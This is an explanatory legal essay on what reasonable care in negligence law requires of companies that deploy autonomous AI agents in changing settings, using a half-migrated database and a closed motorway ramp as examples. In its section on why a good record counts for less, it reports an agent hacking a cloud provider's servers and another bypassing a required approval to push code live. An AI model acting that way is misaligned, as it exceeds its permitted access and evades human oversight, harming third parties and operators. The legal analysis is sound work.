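# What counts as reasonable care for deploying autonomous AI agents in changing environments

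## Autonomous agents, their operators and the duty to take care

The law of negligence judges people and companies that cause unintended harm by whether they took reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. This standard applies to a company that deploys an AI system just as it applies to a driver or a builder. It is harder to apply when the system chooses its own actions and its environment keeps changing, as when a road is under repair, a street floods, or a computer system is halfway through an upgrade.

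Suppose a company that sells appointment software to dental clinics spends a weekend moving its customer database from an old server to a new one. By Saturday afternoon, some tables exist only on the old server, some only on the new one, and some on both. An engineer asks a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code) to clear an error that has been stopping the nightly backup. The agent has passwords for both servers, and it finds two tables with almost the same name. One holds the only complete copy of the clinics' bookings for the coming month, but no program has read it since Friday, and deleting it would clear the error.

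Suppose a driverless car with one passenger is heading for a motorway exit ramp at dusk. Its map is four days old and shows the ramp open. At noon a road crew closed the ramp to resurface it, posted a notice on the road authority's website and put out a sign and a row of cones. A lorry has since knocked two cones aside, leaving a gap about as wide as a car, and three workers are standing beyond it.

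Both cases are invented, and in both the agent might still stop and ask someone. But by then the companies have already made most of the choices a court would look at. The software company gave the agent the passwords and let it run that weekend. The car's operator decided how old a map could get before its fleet stopped using it.

### The agent and the people around it

An autonomous agent is an AI system, in software or in a machine, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without anyone approving each step. Definitions vary, but *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) drew from a working group of lawyers, identifies the features that matter for liability: how far the system runs without human intervention, whether it can break a goal into steps and try another way when one fails,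 and what it can change in the world through its tools. The OECD's explainer *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* notes that this world can be physical or virtual, so a coding agent and a self-driving car both count.

Ordinary software, unlike an autonomous agent, follows rules set by its programmer. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares it to a vending machine that dispenses a specified drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. A machine-learning system works out its own rules from examples, and neither the people who build it nor the people who run it completely determine its behaviour in advance. For the question of care, though, the important part of the definition is that no one approves each step. Someone who did could catch a bad one, so a company that gives up this check has to take care in deciding what the agent can access,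 where and when it runs, and who monitors it.

That company is the operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys an agent, gives it access and decides where and when it runs. The developer builds the model or the agent that the operator uses. A user gives the agent its tasks or relies on what it does, and a third party is anyone else its actions affect. In the database case, the operator is the software company, the developer is the AI firm that supplied the coding agent, the user is the engineer, and the patients are third parties. The clinics fall between users and third parties, since they have a contract with the software company but didn't choose the agent. In the motorway case, the passenger is the user and the road workers are third parties. If the company that runs the car also built its driving system, it is both operator and developer.

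Third parties are in the weakest position because they often cannot guard against a system they don't know is there. Herbosch therefore argues that the cost of their injuries should fall mostly on developers and operators, who can do something to prevent them. This is a proposal about what liability law should achieve, and courts do not yet apply it as a rule.

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. It defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. The Act uses "operator" as an umbrella term, and the table of definitions from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, lists both providers and deployers under it. A private person who runs an agent on a home computer for personal use would be an operator in the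 ordinary sense but not a deployer under the Act.

### What a claimant has to prove

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for new technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement is a careful but non-binding account of how existing English law would treat AI. Whittaker, a member of its expert group, explains in a summary, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, that AI is not a legal person, so nobody can be liable for an AI system's wrongs in the way an employer is liable for an employee's. A claimant cannot sue the AI itself and has to find a person or company that did something wrong. Where no contract connects the two sides, the main way to do that is a negligence claim, which requires duty, breach, causation and recoverable harm.

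Duty means that the defendant was legally required to take care for this claimant's safety or interests. American courts seldom spend long on it. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes the modern trend as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, which defendants rarely contest. California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (Judicial Council of California, 2024), does not list duty among the things a claimant must prove. It lists negligence, harm, and the negligence being a substantial factor in causing the harm. Singapore's test is stricter because it also considers how close the relationship between the two sides was. The IMDA group doubted whether a company that supplies a personal-assistant agent is close enough to a stranger whose servers the agent breaks into, because a duty that wide would be owed to the whole world.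 The road workers would have little trouble establishing a duty, since drivers plainly owe care to people on the road, but a dental patient suing a software company two contracts away might have more.

Most of the difficulty with agents concerns breach, the failure to take reasonable care. Under the Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), a person is negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something that such a person would. An operator can therefore be negligent by leaving an agent running as well as by starting it. Choi explains that the test is objective, so a newly licensed teenager and a racing driver must meet the same standard when driving, and that following industry practice is not a complete defence if the whole industry is too lax. The care required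 still varies with the danger. In a passage quoted in the instruction, the California Supreme Court referred to "due care commensurate with the risk posed by the conduct".

Long practice has settled some of what reasonable care requires of drivers. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) says that drivers must keep a lookout for pedestrians and obstacles and control their speed. No jury instruction lists the equivalent for a coding agent working in a half-moved database. The closest equivalent is official advice such as the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Giving an agent the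 passwords to both servers on the weekend of the move would be hard to reconcile with that advice. But the advice is not a rule of negligence, and a court could find that a company departed from it and still acted reasonably.

Causation has two parts. The first is the factual question of whether the harm would have happened anyway. If the company's own moving script was going to wipe the bookings table on Sunday, the agent's deletion on Saturday may have caused the clinics no loss. Whittaker notes that English courts can relax this test and ask whether the defendant materially contributed to the damage. The second part excludes harm that was too remote to foresee. An agent's unpredictability usually does not protect its operator here, because courts ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable and mostly ignore exactly how it happened. The IMDA group discussed a trading agent that loses other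 people's money by stealing from their accounts. Its operator may not have foreseen theft, but it could certainly have foreseen that a trading agent might lose money. This argument has a limit, and some of the group came close to it. Everyone knows that agents do surprising things, but "something surprising" is not a type of harm. If an agent used for everyday errands turns to hacking, it may have gone further than its operator could reasonably have foreseen.

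The last element is harm of a kind that the law compensates. Bodily injury and property damage qualify. Lost income without physical damage often does not, though Choi notes that data-breach claims have become an exception in American courts. A patient whose infection spreads because an urgent appointment was lost has therefore suffered recoverable harm, while a clinic that loses income because its Monday appointments went unfilled will probably have to rely on its contract. Near misses don't qualify either, so an operator who was careless every weekend for a year would owe no damages in negligence if no harm resulted.

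Three related kinds of liability apply different tests. Contract law enforces what the parties promised each other, which helps the clinics but ordinarily not their patients. In product liability, courts consider whether the product supplied was defective, and examine the product before anyone's conduct. Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm whether or not it took care. How much these help someone harmed by a software agent depends on the country. According to Whittaker, English product liability currently covers AI only inside tangible goods such as robots. By contrast, IMDA notes that the European Union's revised rules cover defects in AI systems that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026.

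Whittaker writes that very few AI liability cases have reached the courts, so most of what lawyers say about agents and negligence applies old principles to facts that no judge has yet considered.

### Settings that change

Engineers who build driverless cars use the term "operational design domain" for the operating conditions in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", a definition that BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes from the engineering society SAE. These conditions can include weather, place, time of day and the presence or absence of certain road features. An international vocabulary for transport systems, in its entry on *operational design domain*, gives the example of a car that drives itself only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the lane markings are good and the road is not under construction. If road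 work began on a ramp, the ramp would no longer be in that car's domain.

A stated domain is useful only if someone notices when its conditions no longer hold. In its guidance on assuring autonomous systems, the University of York asks for proof that a vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, it may have to narrow them. The published definitions concern driving, but an operator could write a similar description for a coding agent, stating which server is live, whether a working backup exists, and whether anyone else is changing the database tables.

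A setting is unstable when it differs from the agent's test environment because someone is still building or changing the setting, or because the setting has stopped working properly. A setting can be unstable in at least four ways, which can overlap.

- The setting can be *unfinished*, like a building site where the stairs have no railings yet, or a new online service whose access rules nobody has written.
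- It can be *in transition* between two working states. The old server was safe on Thursday and the new one may be safe on Tuesday, but on Saturday neither holds a full set of records, and a table that looks abandoned may be the one that matters.
- It can be *degraded*. Floodwater covers the lane markings, or a server answers some requests and drops others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a scenario in which a group of agents overloads its own system, parts of it fail, some agents start producing invented results, and others accept those results as true.
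- Or it can be *changed by others*, perhaps without the operator's knowledge. The ramp is one example. Another comes from the same guidance, where a company checks a purchasing agent's permissions once, at the start, and never again. Other agents come to rely on it, an attacker takes over a minor tool that it uses, and the original permissions now allow fraudulent payments.

An operator's options depend on the kind of change. A database move is scheduled, so the company can switch the agent off for the weekend. A flood may come with an hour's warning or none, so the agent or someone watching it has to detect the change. When other people have altered the setting, the operator may only need to ask them or read the road authority's website.

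### Why a good record counts for less

There is reliably less evidence about an agent's safety in unstable settings, but these settings are not always more dangerous. A car driving slowly past an empty work site may put fewer people at risk than the same car at full speed on an open motorway.

Suppose the fleet's cars have taken 100,000 exit ramps without a collision, and 50 of those ramps had road works. If the runs were independent and alike, a common statistical rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true collision rate, at 95 per cent confidence, at three divided by the number of collision-free runs. That limit is about 3 in 100,000 for ordinary ramps, but 3 in 50, or 6 per cent, for ramps with road works. The company could therefore truthfully advertise 100,000 safe exits and still be unable to rule out a 6 per cent collision rate at road works.

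A second problem is that when an agent's usual route is blocked, it looks for another. In the IMDA paper's main hypothetical, a woman tells her assistant agent to book a popular class at midnight and to check with her before doing anything high-impact. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance. The agent reasons that she is asleep and the class may soon be full, so it breaks into the cloud provider's servers and exposes other customers' documents. The working group also heard of a real agent that had fixed a bug while the head of engineering, who had to approve the change, was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval and pushed the fix to the live system.

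One of these stories is made up and the other is an anecdote that names no company, so they can't establish how often agents behave like this, but they do show how it can happen. Trying another method when the first one fails is part of what makes a system an agent, and it is much of the reason people buy one. When many methods are blocked, the same ability leads the agent to use methods that nobody tested.

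The car's operator could have read about the closed ramp at noon, so it presumably owes the workers more care than it would owe the traffic on an ordinary evening. How much more care does it owe, and does that amount keep rising with the danger? It would help operators to know beforehand. Could a legislature, a standards body or the company itself have written down what moving weekend required, or does reasonable care depend so much on the circumstances that only a court can decide afterward? If the software company insists that it was careful, someone has to be able to check, ideally before a month of appointments are lost.

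## How the care required rises with the danger

The best-known account of how care rises with danger comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a dispute over a barge decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges on her outer side. A tug's crew adjusted her lines while moving barges nearby. Soon afterwards the row broke loose and drifted downriver, where a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. Her bargee, whose job was to look after her, had gone ashore at five the evening before. The barge's owner sued for its losses, and the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless too.

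Courts had reached different results in earlier cases about absent bargees. Judge Learned Hand explained that there could be no general rule, because the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under what lawyers call the Hand formula, an owner who skips a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L.

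Hand stressed that the danger varies with place and time, and is greater when a storm threatens or in a crowded harbour where crews keep shifting the barges. In wartime New York, on a short January day, crews were moving barges constantly, and someone was likely to do the work carelessly. Hand therefore thought it fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours, unless he had a good excuse for leaving. This bargee had none, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand did not decide whether a bargee had to stay at night, and he accepted that the man must be able to go ashore sometimes. He put no figures on his three variables, and used the algebra to explain a judgment he had reached by considering conditions in the harbour.

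### One more precaution at a time

The American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of the law, states the same idea in section 3 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts. The primary factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the "burden of precautions to eliminate or reduce the risk of harm" (quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*). Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, reads the section as the Hand formula without the algebra, with one addition. The word "foreseeable" makes P and L the values that a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand, so a court should not use figures known only in hindsight.

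Taken literally, Hand's inequality compares the cost of a precaution with the whole risk, but few precautions remove the whole risk. It would require a $900 guard rail where the expected loss from falls is $1,000, even if the rail prevented only half of the falls and so saved only $500. A better, marginal test compares the cost of one more precaution with the expected loss that this precaution removes. If P and L are the values without the precaution, and P′ and L′ are the values with it, the precaution is due when its cost is less than PL − P′L′. The Restatement's phrase "eliminate or reduce" allows this reading.

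It is also unclear whose costs belong in B. Perry (2024) gives the example of a bus driver who could slow down at a cost of $50 and spare pedestrians $500 worth of risk. If that is the only cost, failing to slow down is plainly unreasonable. But suppose the passengers are medical staff going to a hospital, and the delay deprives the public of $480 worth of medical services. The full cost is then $530, more than the benefit. Perry argues that the traditional definition of negligence leaves out the $480 and so leads the driver to take a precaution that does more harm than good.

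The dental software company could face the same problem. If it switched its agent off for the weekend, there might be nobody to clear the backup error, and the clinics would bear part of that risk. A company that considered only its own inconvenience would underestimate the harm that switching the agent off could cause.

### Severity and likelihood in two English cases

English judges weigh similar factors without the algebra. Two decisions reported in 1951 show the effect of individual factors.

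In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), the House of Lords, then the highest court, based its decision on how severe the possible injury was. Edward Paris worked in a council garage and was practically blind in his left eye. In May 1947 he was hitting a bolt with a steel hammer when a chip of metal flew into his right eye and blinded it. The council had not given him goggles. The trial judge found the council negligent, but the Court of Appeal reversed, reasoning that an employer must take more care when a worker is more likely to be injured, but not when the injury would be more serious. The House of Lords rejected that reasoning and restored the finding of negligence.

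Lord Simonds, one of the judges, would have ruled for the council. A witness with 37 years' experience of repair shops had never seen a mechanic wear goggles for this work, and Simonds thought an employer would not be negligent for failing to provide them generally. But even he agreed that the gravity of the injury counted. A chip was no more likely to hit Paris than anyone else in the garage, but it could blind him because he had only one good eye. Similarly, when a company moves its database without a tested backup, its agent may be no more likely to delete the wrong table than before, but the company can no longer count on restoring it.

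In *Bolton v Stone*, a batsman hit a cricket ball over a fence whose top stood 17 feet above the pitch, and it struck a woman on a residential road about 100 yards away. A cricket ball can cause serious injury, and players had hit a few out of the ground before, but the club won because the chance of one hitting somebody on that road was so small. Lord Reid pointed out, in a passage quoted in the High Court's *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), that if foreseeability alone settled the matter, a court would have to treat the busiest street and the quietest country lane alike. He thought the case was close to the borderline, and warned that clubs with no past accidents were not always "safe to go on in reliance on past immunity".

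That warning applies to an operator whose agent has a clean record. If someone lowered the fence or opened a school across the road, the club's decades with little trouble would be weak evidence of the risk next season.

*Lewis* itself shows that judges are far from applying Hand's formula arithmetically. A ball hit Phoebe Lewis in the eye on a path beside the boundary of a cricket pitch in Battersea Park. The trial judge awarded her £16,911.84 because the council had put up no warning, noting that a movable sign could be put out only during matches. The council won its appeal. *Liability for Accident in Public Park* (Goudie, 2020) reports that the High Court held that the council had no duty to warn, and that a court must consider how serious an accident could be, how likely one is, and what measures could prevent it. Those are Hand's three variables, but because a portable sign costs very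 little, someone applying his formula strictly could well have sided with Lewis.

### The database move in figures

The following example, with invented figures, shows how quickly the answer can change. Suppose an engineer can review the agent's plan before each run. Each review costs $60 in working time and stops 90 per cent of serious errors.

| | Settled system | During the move |
|---|---|---|
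| Chance of a serious error per run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss if it happens | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected loss per run | $50 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss that review removes | $45 | $1,800 |
| Cost of review | $60 | $60 |
| Is review due? | No | Yes |

In the settled system the company would spend $60 to save $45, so reasonable care doesn't require the review. During the move errors are ten times as likely, because two tables have nearly the same name and some records exist in only one place. They are also four times as costly, because nobody has tested the backups. The review now saves $1,800. Either change alone would have been enough to require the review, because the higher probability raises the saving to $450 and the higher loss raises it to $180.

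The marginal form also shows when to stop adding reviews. One review during the move leaves an expected loss of $200 per run. If a second engineer catches 90 per cent of the errors that the first one misses, the second review saves another $180 and costs $60, so reasonable care requires it. A third would save only $18, which is less than it costs. Comparing the total cost of three reviews ($180) with the total risk ($2,000) would have justified all three. In practice, a second reviewer often misses the same errors as the first, especially if both read the same summary by the agent, so the second review may save less than $180.

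The probability of error is the least reliable figure. Suppose the company's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. During the move, the true probability then lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the review saves between $180 and $18,000. Reasonable care requires the review across that whole range, so the company doesn't need a better estimate before it acts. In the settled system, the review saves between $4.50 and $450, and whether it is required depends on the true probability.

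In the settled system, too, the two possible mistakes differ in size. The company wastes about $55 a run if it reviews when the low estimate is true, but gives up $390 if it skips the review when the high estimate is true. With equal weight on the low, middle and high estimates, the average saving is about $167, so the review is required even on an ordinary Thursday. Equal weights are a strong assumption, and a company with years of clean logs could fairly put more weight on the low estimate, but those logs would not justify doing so for the weekend of the move.

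### One standard or several

The precautions required clearly increase with the danger. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether dangerous activities call for a higher standard of care, or whether the same standard requires more precautions when the danger is greater.

American courts once held railways and bus companies to a special duty of "utmost care" towards passengers. The rule spread in the nineteenth century, when steam trains were new and injured many people. New York's highest court abandoned it in *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority* (1998). In 1989, a passenger had badly hurt his back when his seat on a Manhattan bus collapsed as he sat down. Records suggested that mechanics might have worked on the seat 11 days earlier. The trial judge told the jury that the bus company owed the highest degree of care that human prudence and foresight could suggest, and the jury found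 for the passenger.

The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial. It held that the law recognises one standard, reasonable care under the circumstances, and quoted a leading textbook's statement that "there are only different amounts of care, as a matter of fact". It drew on a 1919 Indiana case that described the care required as rising and falling with the danger, with the jury deciding how much a particular situation needs. It also cited its own earlier ruling on high-voltage lines in a residential neighbourhood, where the ordinary negligence standard was enough to require unusually strong precautions.

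The court also had practical reasons. New York's old rule covered defects in a railway's track or machinery but not a driver's mistakes or a slippery platform, so judges had to classify the equipment before they could tell the jury which standard applied. A jury that hears "highest degree of care" may also look for a fault in whatever the company did.

Some have suggested reviving "utmost care" for AI developers. Choi doubts that it would help, because many courts and commentators do not believe anyone can tell degrees of care apart, and "reasonable care plus more" is at least as vague as reasonable care. He also warns that without clear limits, the standard could turn into strict liability.

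The same reasoning applies to operators. A special higher standard for unstable settings would lead to arguments about whether a database was "in transition" at a given moment. Under a single standard, a court can directly consider the untested backups and the near-identical table names, but the operator has little way to know in advance how much care a jury will expect.

### The British preference for safety

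Read strictly, the Hand formula does not require a precaution that costs a dollar more than it saves. British health and safety law is more demanding. Many of its duties require companies to reduce risk to a level "as low as is reasonably practicable". The leading case on what that phrase means is the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in *Edwards v National Coal Board*.

*Edwards* concerned an underground road in a coal mine. As CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) summarises it, a 1911 statute required the mine's owner to secure the roof and sides of such roads. The owner could avoid liability only by proving that this had not been reasonably practicable, whereas in an ordinary negligence claim the injured person has to prove that the defendant should have done more. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time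 and trouble of preventing it, and would succeed only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, "the less will be the weight to be given to the factor of cost".

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes this to mean that a company may have to spend somewhat more than the benefit to reduce a small risk, and several times the benefit to reduce a large one. HSE admits that no court has settled the point and that it has no formula for the right multiple. It says that, as a rule of thumb, its nuclear safety staff start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

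HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* considers a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. On these figures, preventing the casualties is worth only £9,283 because the explosion is so unlikely. But if that value is multiplied by a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

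These multiples would change the result in the database example. In the settled system, the review costs $60 and saves $45, a ratio of about 1.3, so the Hand formula would not require it but a factor of 2 would. During the move, a factor of 10 would justify spending up to $18,000 a run, and at that price the company would do better to switch the agent off. The comparison is only an illustration, because the British rule covers risks to health and safety, not a clinic's lost income. The rule fits a robot on a building site much better.

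HSE tells its inspectors that a measure may cost too much across a whole system and still be reasonably practicable at the places where the risk is especially high. For example, it might be excessive to review every run all year but reasonable to review the runs that touch the half-moved tables. HSE's guidance also lets companies relax their controls when circumstances change, provided the risk stays as low as is reasonably practicable. The extra reviews could end once the move is complete and someone has tested the backups.

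### Precautions that someone has to repeat

The American law professor Mark Grady distinguishes durable precautions, which protect people for a long time, from nondurable ones, which have to be repeated. Fitting a fence is durable and looking out for pedestrians is not. Both kinds appear in the barge case. The lines tying the *Anna C* to the pier might have been enough in a quiet harbour, but crews kept moving the barges around her, and nobody strengthened her lines when they moored five more on her outer side. Hand ruled that an owner cannot always excuse a bargee's absence by showing that the bargee moored the barge properly before leaving.

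In a changing setting, precautions that seemed durable go out of date. An engineer who confirms on Friday that a database table is unused knows only that it was unused when they checked. By Saturday afternoon, another engineer may have made it the only copy of next month's bookings.

A simple model shows how much more checking a greater danger calls for. Suppose each check costs *c*, the setting changes *r* times an hour on average, and an agent working from outdated information causes an expected loss of *h* an hour until the next check. With a check every *T* hours, a change goes unnoticed for about *T*/2 hours. The total cost per hour is then *c*/*T* + *rhT*/2, which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*rh*).

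In an invented example, a check costs $5 and outdated information costs $10 an hour. If the tables change once in 100 hours, the company should check every 10 hours. If they change once every 4 hours, it should check every 2, so 25 times as much change requires five times as much checking. If the hourly loss also quadruples because the backups are untested, the interval falls to one hour. These intervals are valid only if changes come at random and less often than checks, but it is reliable that faster change or greater loss calls for more frequent checks. Likewise, four days may be a sensible age limit for the driverless car's map when the roads seldom change, but much too long in a week when crews are resurfacing the exits.

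Repeating a precaution also creates more chances to miss it. An operator that reviews 99 per cent of 1,000 runs still lets ten go ahead without a review, and if one of those destroys the bookings table, the lawsuit will be about that run. Grady argues that much everyday negligence arises because nobody can repeat a precaution perfectly forever, yet courts seldom excuse a single lapse because the defendant was careful the rest of the time. A sliding standard can therefore be harsher than it looks, because it requires more checks and each missed check may count as a breach.

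Operators therefore have good reason to replace repeated precautions with durable ones where they can. Suppose the software company could test its backups for $3,000, and that a working backup would bring the loss from an error back down from $2 million to $500,000. With one review per run already in place, the test would reduce the remaining expected loss from $200 a run to $50 and pay for itself after 20 runs. The company would still need to review each run, since reviews would cut the expected loss by $450 a run even with a working backup, but an error in a run that somebody forgot to review would do much less damage.

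### Objections to the formula

Critics of the formula often object that nobody knows P, which is a serious problem for agents because their errors are rare, varied and sensitive to their surroundings. But a decision doesn't always need an exact probability. During the move, reasonable care requires the review if the chance of a serious error is above 1 in 30,000 per run, and it is much easier to judge whether the chance is above that threshold than to estimate it exactly. By the rule of thumb for collision-free exits, the company would need about 90,000 error-free runs in similar conditions to be confident that the chance was below the threshold, and it is unlikely to get that many in a move that lasts one weekend.

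British regulators deal with the problem by asking companies to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes. HSE warns that some inputs are uncertain by a factor of three or more, so a company cannot rule out a measure merely because its best estimate comes out slightly against it. Under the American Restatement's commentary, as Zipursky notes, reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely an injury is, so an operator that never looked can't always rely on its ignorance. Neither approach helps much with an error that nobody has thought of, because nobody can estimate its probability, and whether it was foreseeable is a separate question.

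A moral objection to the formula is that it weighs lives against money, which is a different kind of thing. Regulators do put a price on preventing a death. HSE used £1,336,800 in 2003, a figure that is now badly out of date. Suppose the driverless car has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a road worker if it takes the closed ramp, and driving on to the next exit costs £5. At HSE's 2003 figure, avoiding the risk is worth about £1.34, so the car may take the ramp under the bare formula. With a disproportion factor of 3, the operator would have to spend up to about £4 to avoid the risk, so the car may still take the ramp. A factor of 10 raises the limit to about £13, and the car has to drive on.

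Defenders of the formula reply that people cannot avoid comparing lives with costs. Everyone who drives to work accepts some risk of killing someone, and Lord Porter observed in *Bolton v Stone* that if people had to guard against every conceivable injury, no one could safely drive a car. The disproportion factor also gives extra weight to safety, and HSE does not let a company use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk or to avoid established good practice. Juries decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, without having to put a price on a life, and many people would say that such a person would not drive through a gap in the cones to save £5.

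That only partly answers the objection. The driver who risks a life on the way to work is also at risk from other drivers. The road worker gains nothing when the car saves £5 by skipping the detour, and if a court decides that reasonable care did not require the detour, the worker's family will get nothing from a negligence claim.

The formula may also favour the wealthy. If L is the money a victim would lose, then injuring a surgeon costs more than injuring a cleaner, and an operator would owe more care outside a private hospital than outside a hostel. The usual reply is that an operator seldom knows whom its agent will hurt, so it has to plan for an average person. HSE uses average values for deaths and injuries, which are the same for the surgeon and the cleaner. L can also favour people who are worse off, as in *Paris*, where the council owed extra care to a garage hand with one good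 eye.

The defendant's wealth could also distort the result if a struggling start-up could say that it had no money for precautions. For British safety duties, HSE prevents this by disregarding whether a particular company can afford a measure.

The reply about average victims works well for a car, which could hit anyone, but less well for a software agent, whose operator usually has a customer list and knows what each account is worth. The dental company knows which clinics sell implants at $4,000 each and which mostly do check-ups for patients on low incomes. If it could review only half of the agent's runs that weekend, and it measured L by lost revenue, it would review the runs for the implant clinics.

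## What an operator must know and what it must control

An operator can weigh only the dangers it knows about, so a company whose agent has caused harm will often plead ignorance. The dental software company might say that nobody told its engineer where the bookings were. The car's operator might say that its map showed an open ramp. A court will test these excuses by asking what each company should have known and what it could have done about it.

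### What counts as knowing

A company has actual knowledge of a hazard when someone there notices or hears about it. Suppose the colleague in charge of the database move had emailed the engineer that the bookings table now existed on only one server. American courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in doing their jobs, so the company would gain little by showing that the engineer forgot the email before starting the agent.

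A company should have known of a hazard if it had the relevant information and a reasonable person would have understood it. For example, a reasonable person who saw two tables with almost the same name on the weekend of a data migration would suspect that one was a copy of the other and that somebody should check which was complete.

A company had a duty to look for information held elsewhere if a reasonable person would have looked for it, as with the closure notice on the road authority's website. Judges often treat this duty as part of what a defendant should have known. Keeping it separate is useful, though, because looking for information takes time and money, and a court can weigh that burden like the burden of any other precaution.

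Suppose it costs $10 of working time to ask the migration team which tables have moved. During the move, the answer changes the agent's instructions in 1 run in 20, and each time it removes a 1 in 100 chance of losing $2 million. Asking saves an average of $1,000 a run. In a settled system, the answer might matter in only 1 run in 1,000, when it would remove the same 1 in 100 chance of losing $500,000. Asking would then save an average of $5 a run, and the company could reasonably skip it.

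As Abungu explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), American courts judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time. If a car arrives at a ramp at dusk, a notice posted there at noon or an earlier accident on the ramp would count against the car's operator, but a notice posted a minute after the car arrived would not.

The law is less clear when only the agent has the information. The car's cameras may have recorded the cones even though no one at the company saw them. The nearest precedent is *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore contract case that IMDA discusses. A cryptocurrency exchange lost access to outside prices because it had failed to update its security credentials, and a trader's program then sold currency on the exchange at about 250 times the market rate. The majority decided whether the trader knew of the mistake by considering what the programmer had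 in mind when writing the program. A dissenting judge would have considered what any reasonable trader would have thought of those prices.

The IMDA group doubted that the majority's approach suits agents, which can make choices their programmers never considered. That doubt may matter less in a negligence claim, because a court could find that the company should have known about the closure if the car recorded the cones and the company had no way of using the recording.

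### The kind of harm and the way it happens

The leading British case on foreseeability, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), concerns unfinished road works. In November 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a canvas tent, with paraffin lamps around it, while they took a tea break. Two boys aged eight and ten were exploring it when one of the lamps fell into the hole and paraffin vapour exploded. The younger boy fell in and suffered severe burns. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords allowed the claim, holding that the workers should have foreseen that a lamp might burn a child, and that it didn't matter that the burns came about in an unexpected way.

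A year later the Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, in which a worker knocked a cover into a bath of molten chemicals. A splash would have been foreseeable, but the cover reacted with the heat in a way nobody then knew about, causing an eruption a minute or two later. The eruption burned a man standing nearby, and he lost his claim. The victims in both cases suffered burns, so the decisions are hard to reconcile, and they show how much the outcome depends on how broadly a court describes the harm.

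American law is slightly more favorable to defendants than *Hughes*. Abungu writes that courts decide whether someone was careless by looking at the whole range of dangers the conduct created, so a drunk driver who hits a mailbox is as negligent as one who kills two teenagers. But a claim can still fail if the jury finds that the harm was too remote because it came through an unexpected chain of events.

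Each side will therefore describe what happened in the way that helps its case. The clinics would say that their supplier's agent destroyed customer records, which anyone could foresee from an agent that can delete tables. The software company would say that the agent misread a near-duplicate table while clearing a backup error. *Hughes* supports the clinics' description.

### Unpredictability as a design choice

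Many legal scholars have worried that AI is too unpredictable for negligence law, because even its developers cannot foresee what it will do. Abungu replies that developers are responsible for much of this unpredictability. His argument has four premises.

1. Engineers choose what to leave out of a design. Someone designing a coffee machine specifies water and beans going in and coffee coming out, and leaves open where the beans come from. Such choices also affect who is responsible for what.
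2. Developers chose to make AI hard to understand. They build agents on very large neural networks because these perform better than simpler models whose workings people can follow.
3. Developers also chose to make agents autonomous. In reinforcement learning, for example, they specify a reward and let the system find its own ways of earning it, so they can no longer specify what it will do in every situation.
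4. A developer that accepts unpredictability in exchange for better performance should not be able to use it to defeat an injured person's claim. Abungu compares this to American cases in which the defendant's own conduct had left the claimant without evidence, and the court shifted the burden of proof.

Abungu concludes that courts should relax foreseeability where it blocks such claims, but he proposes a fairly narrow change. In some states, including New York, judges examine the facts closely before deciding whether the defendant owed any duty, so a developer can end a case before a jury hears it. Abungu wants those courts to recognise a duty covering any personal injury caused by an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). Under that duty, if a hospital's scheduling agent moved a heart patient down the surgery list and the patient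 died, the developer could not end the case by arguing that nobody could have predicted this error. A jury would still decide, under the existing rules, whether the developer had been careless and whether the harm was too remote.

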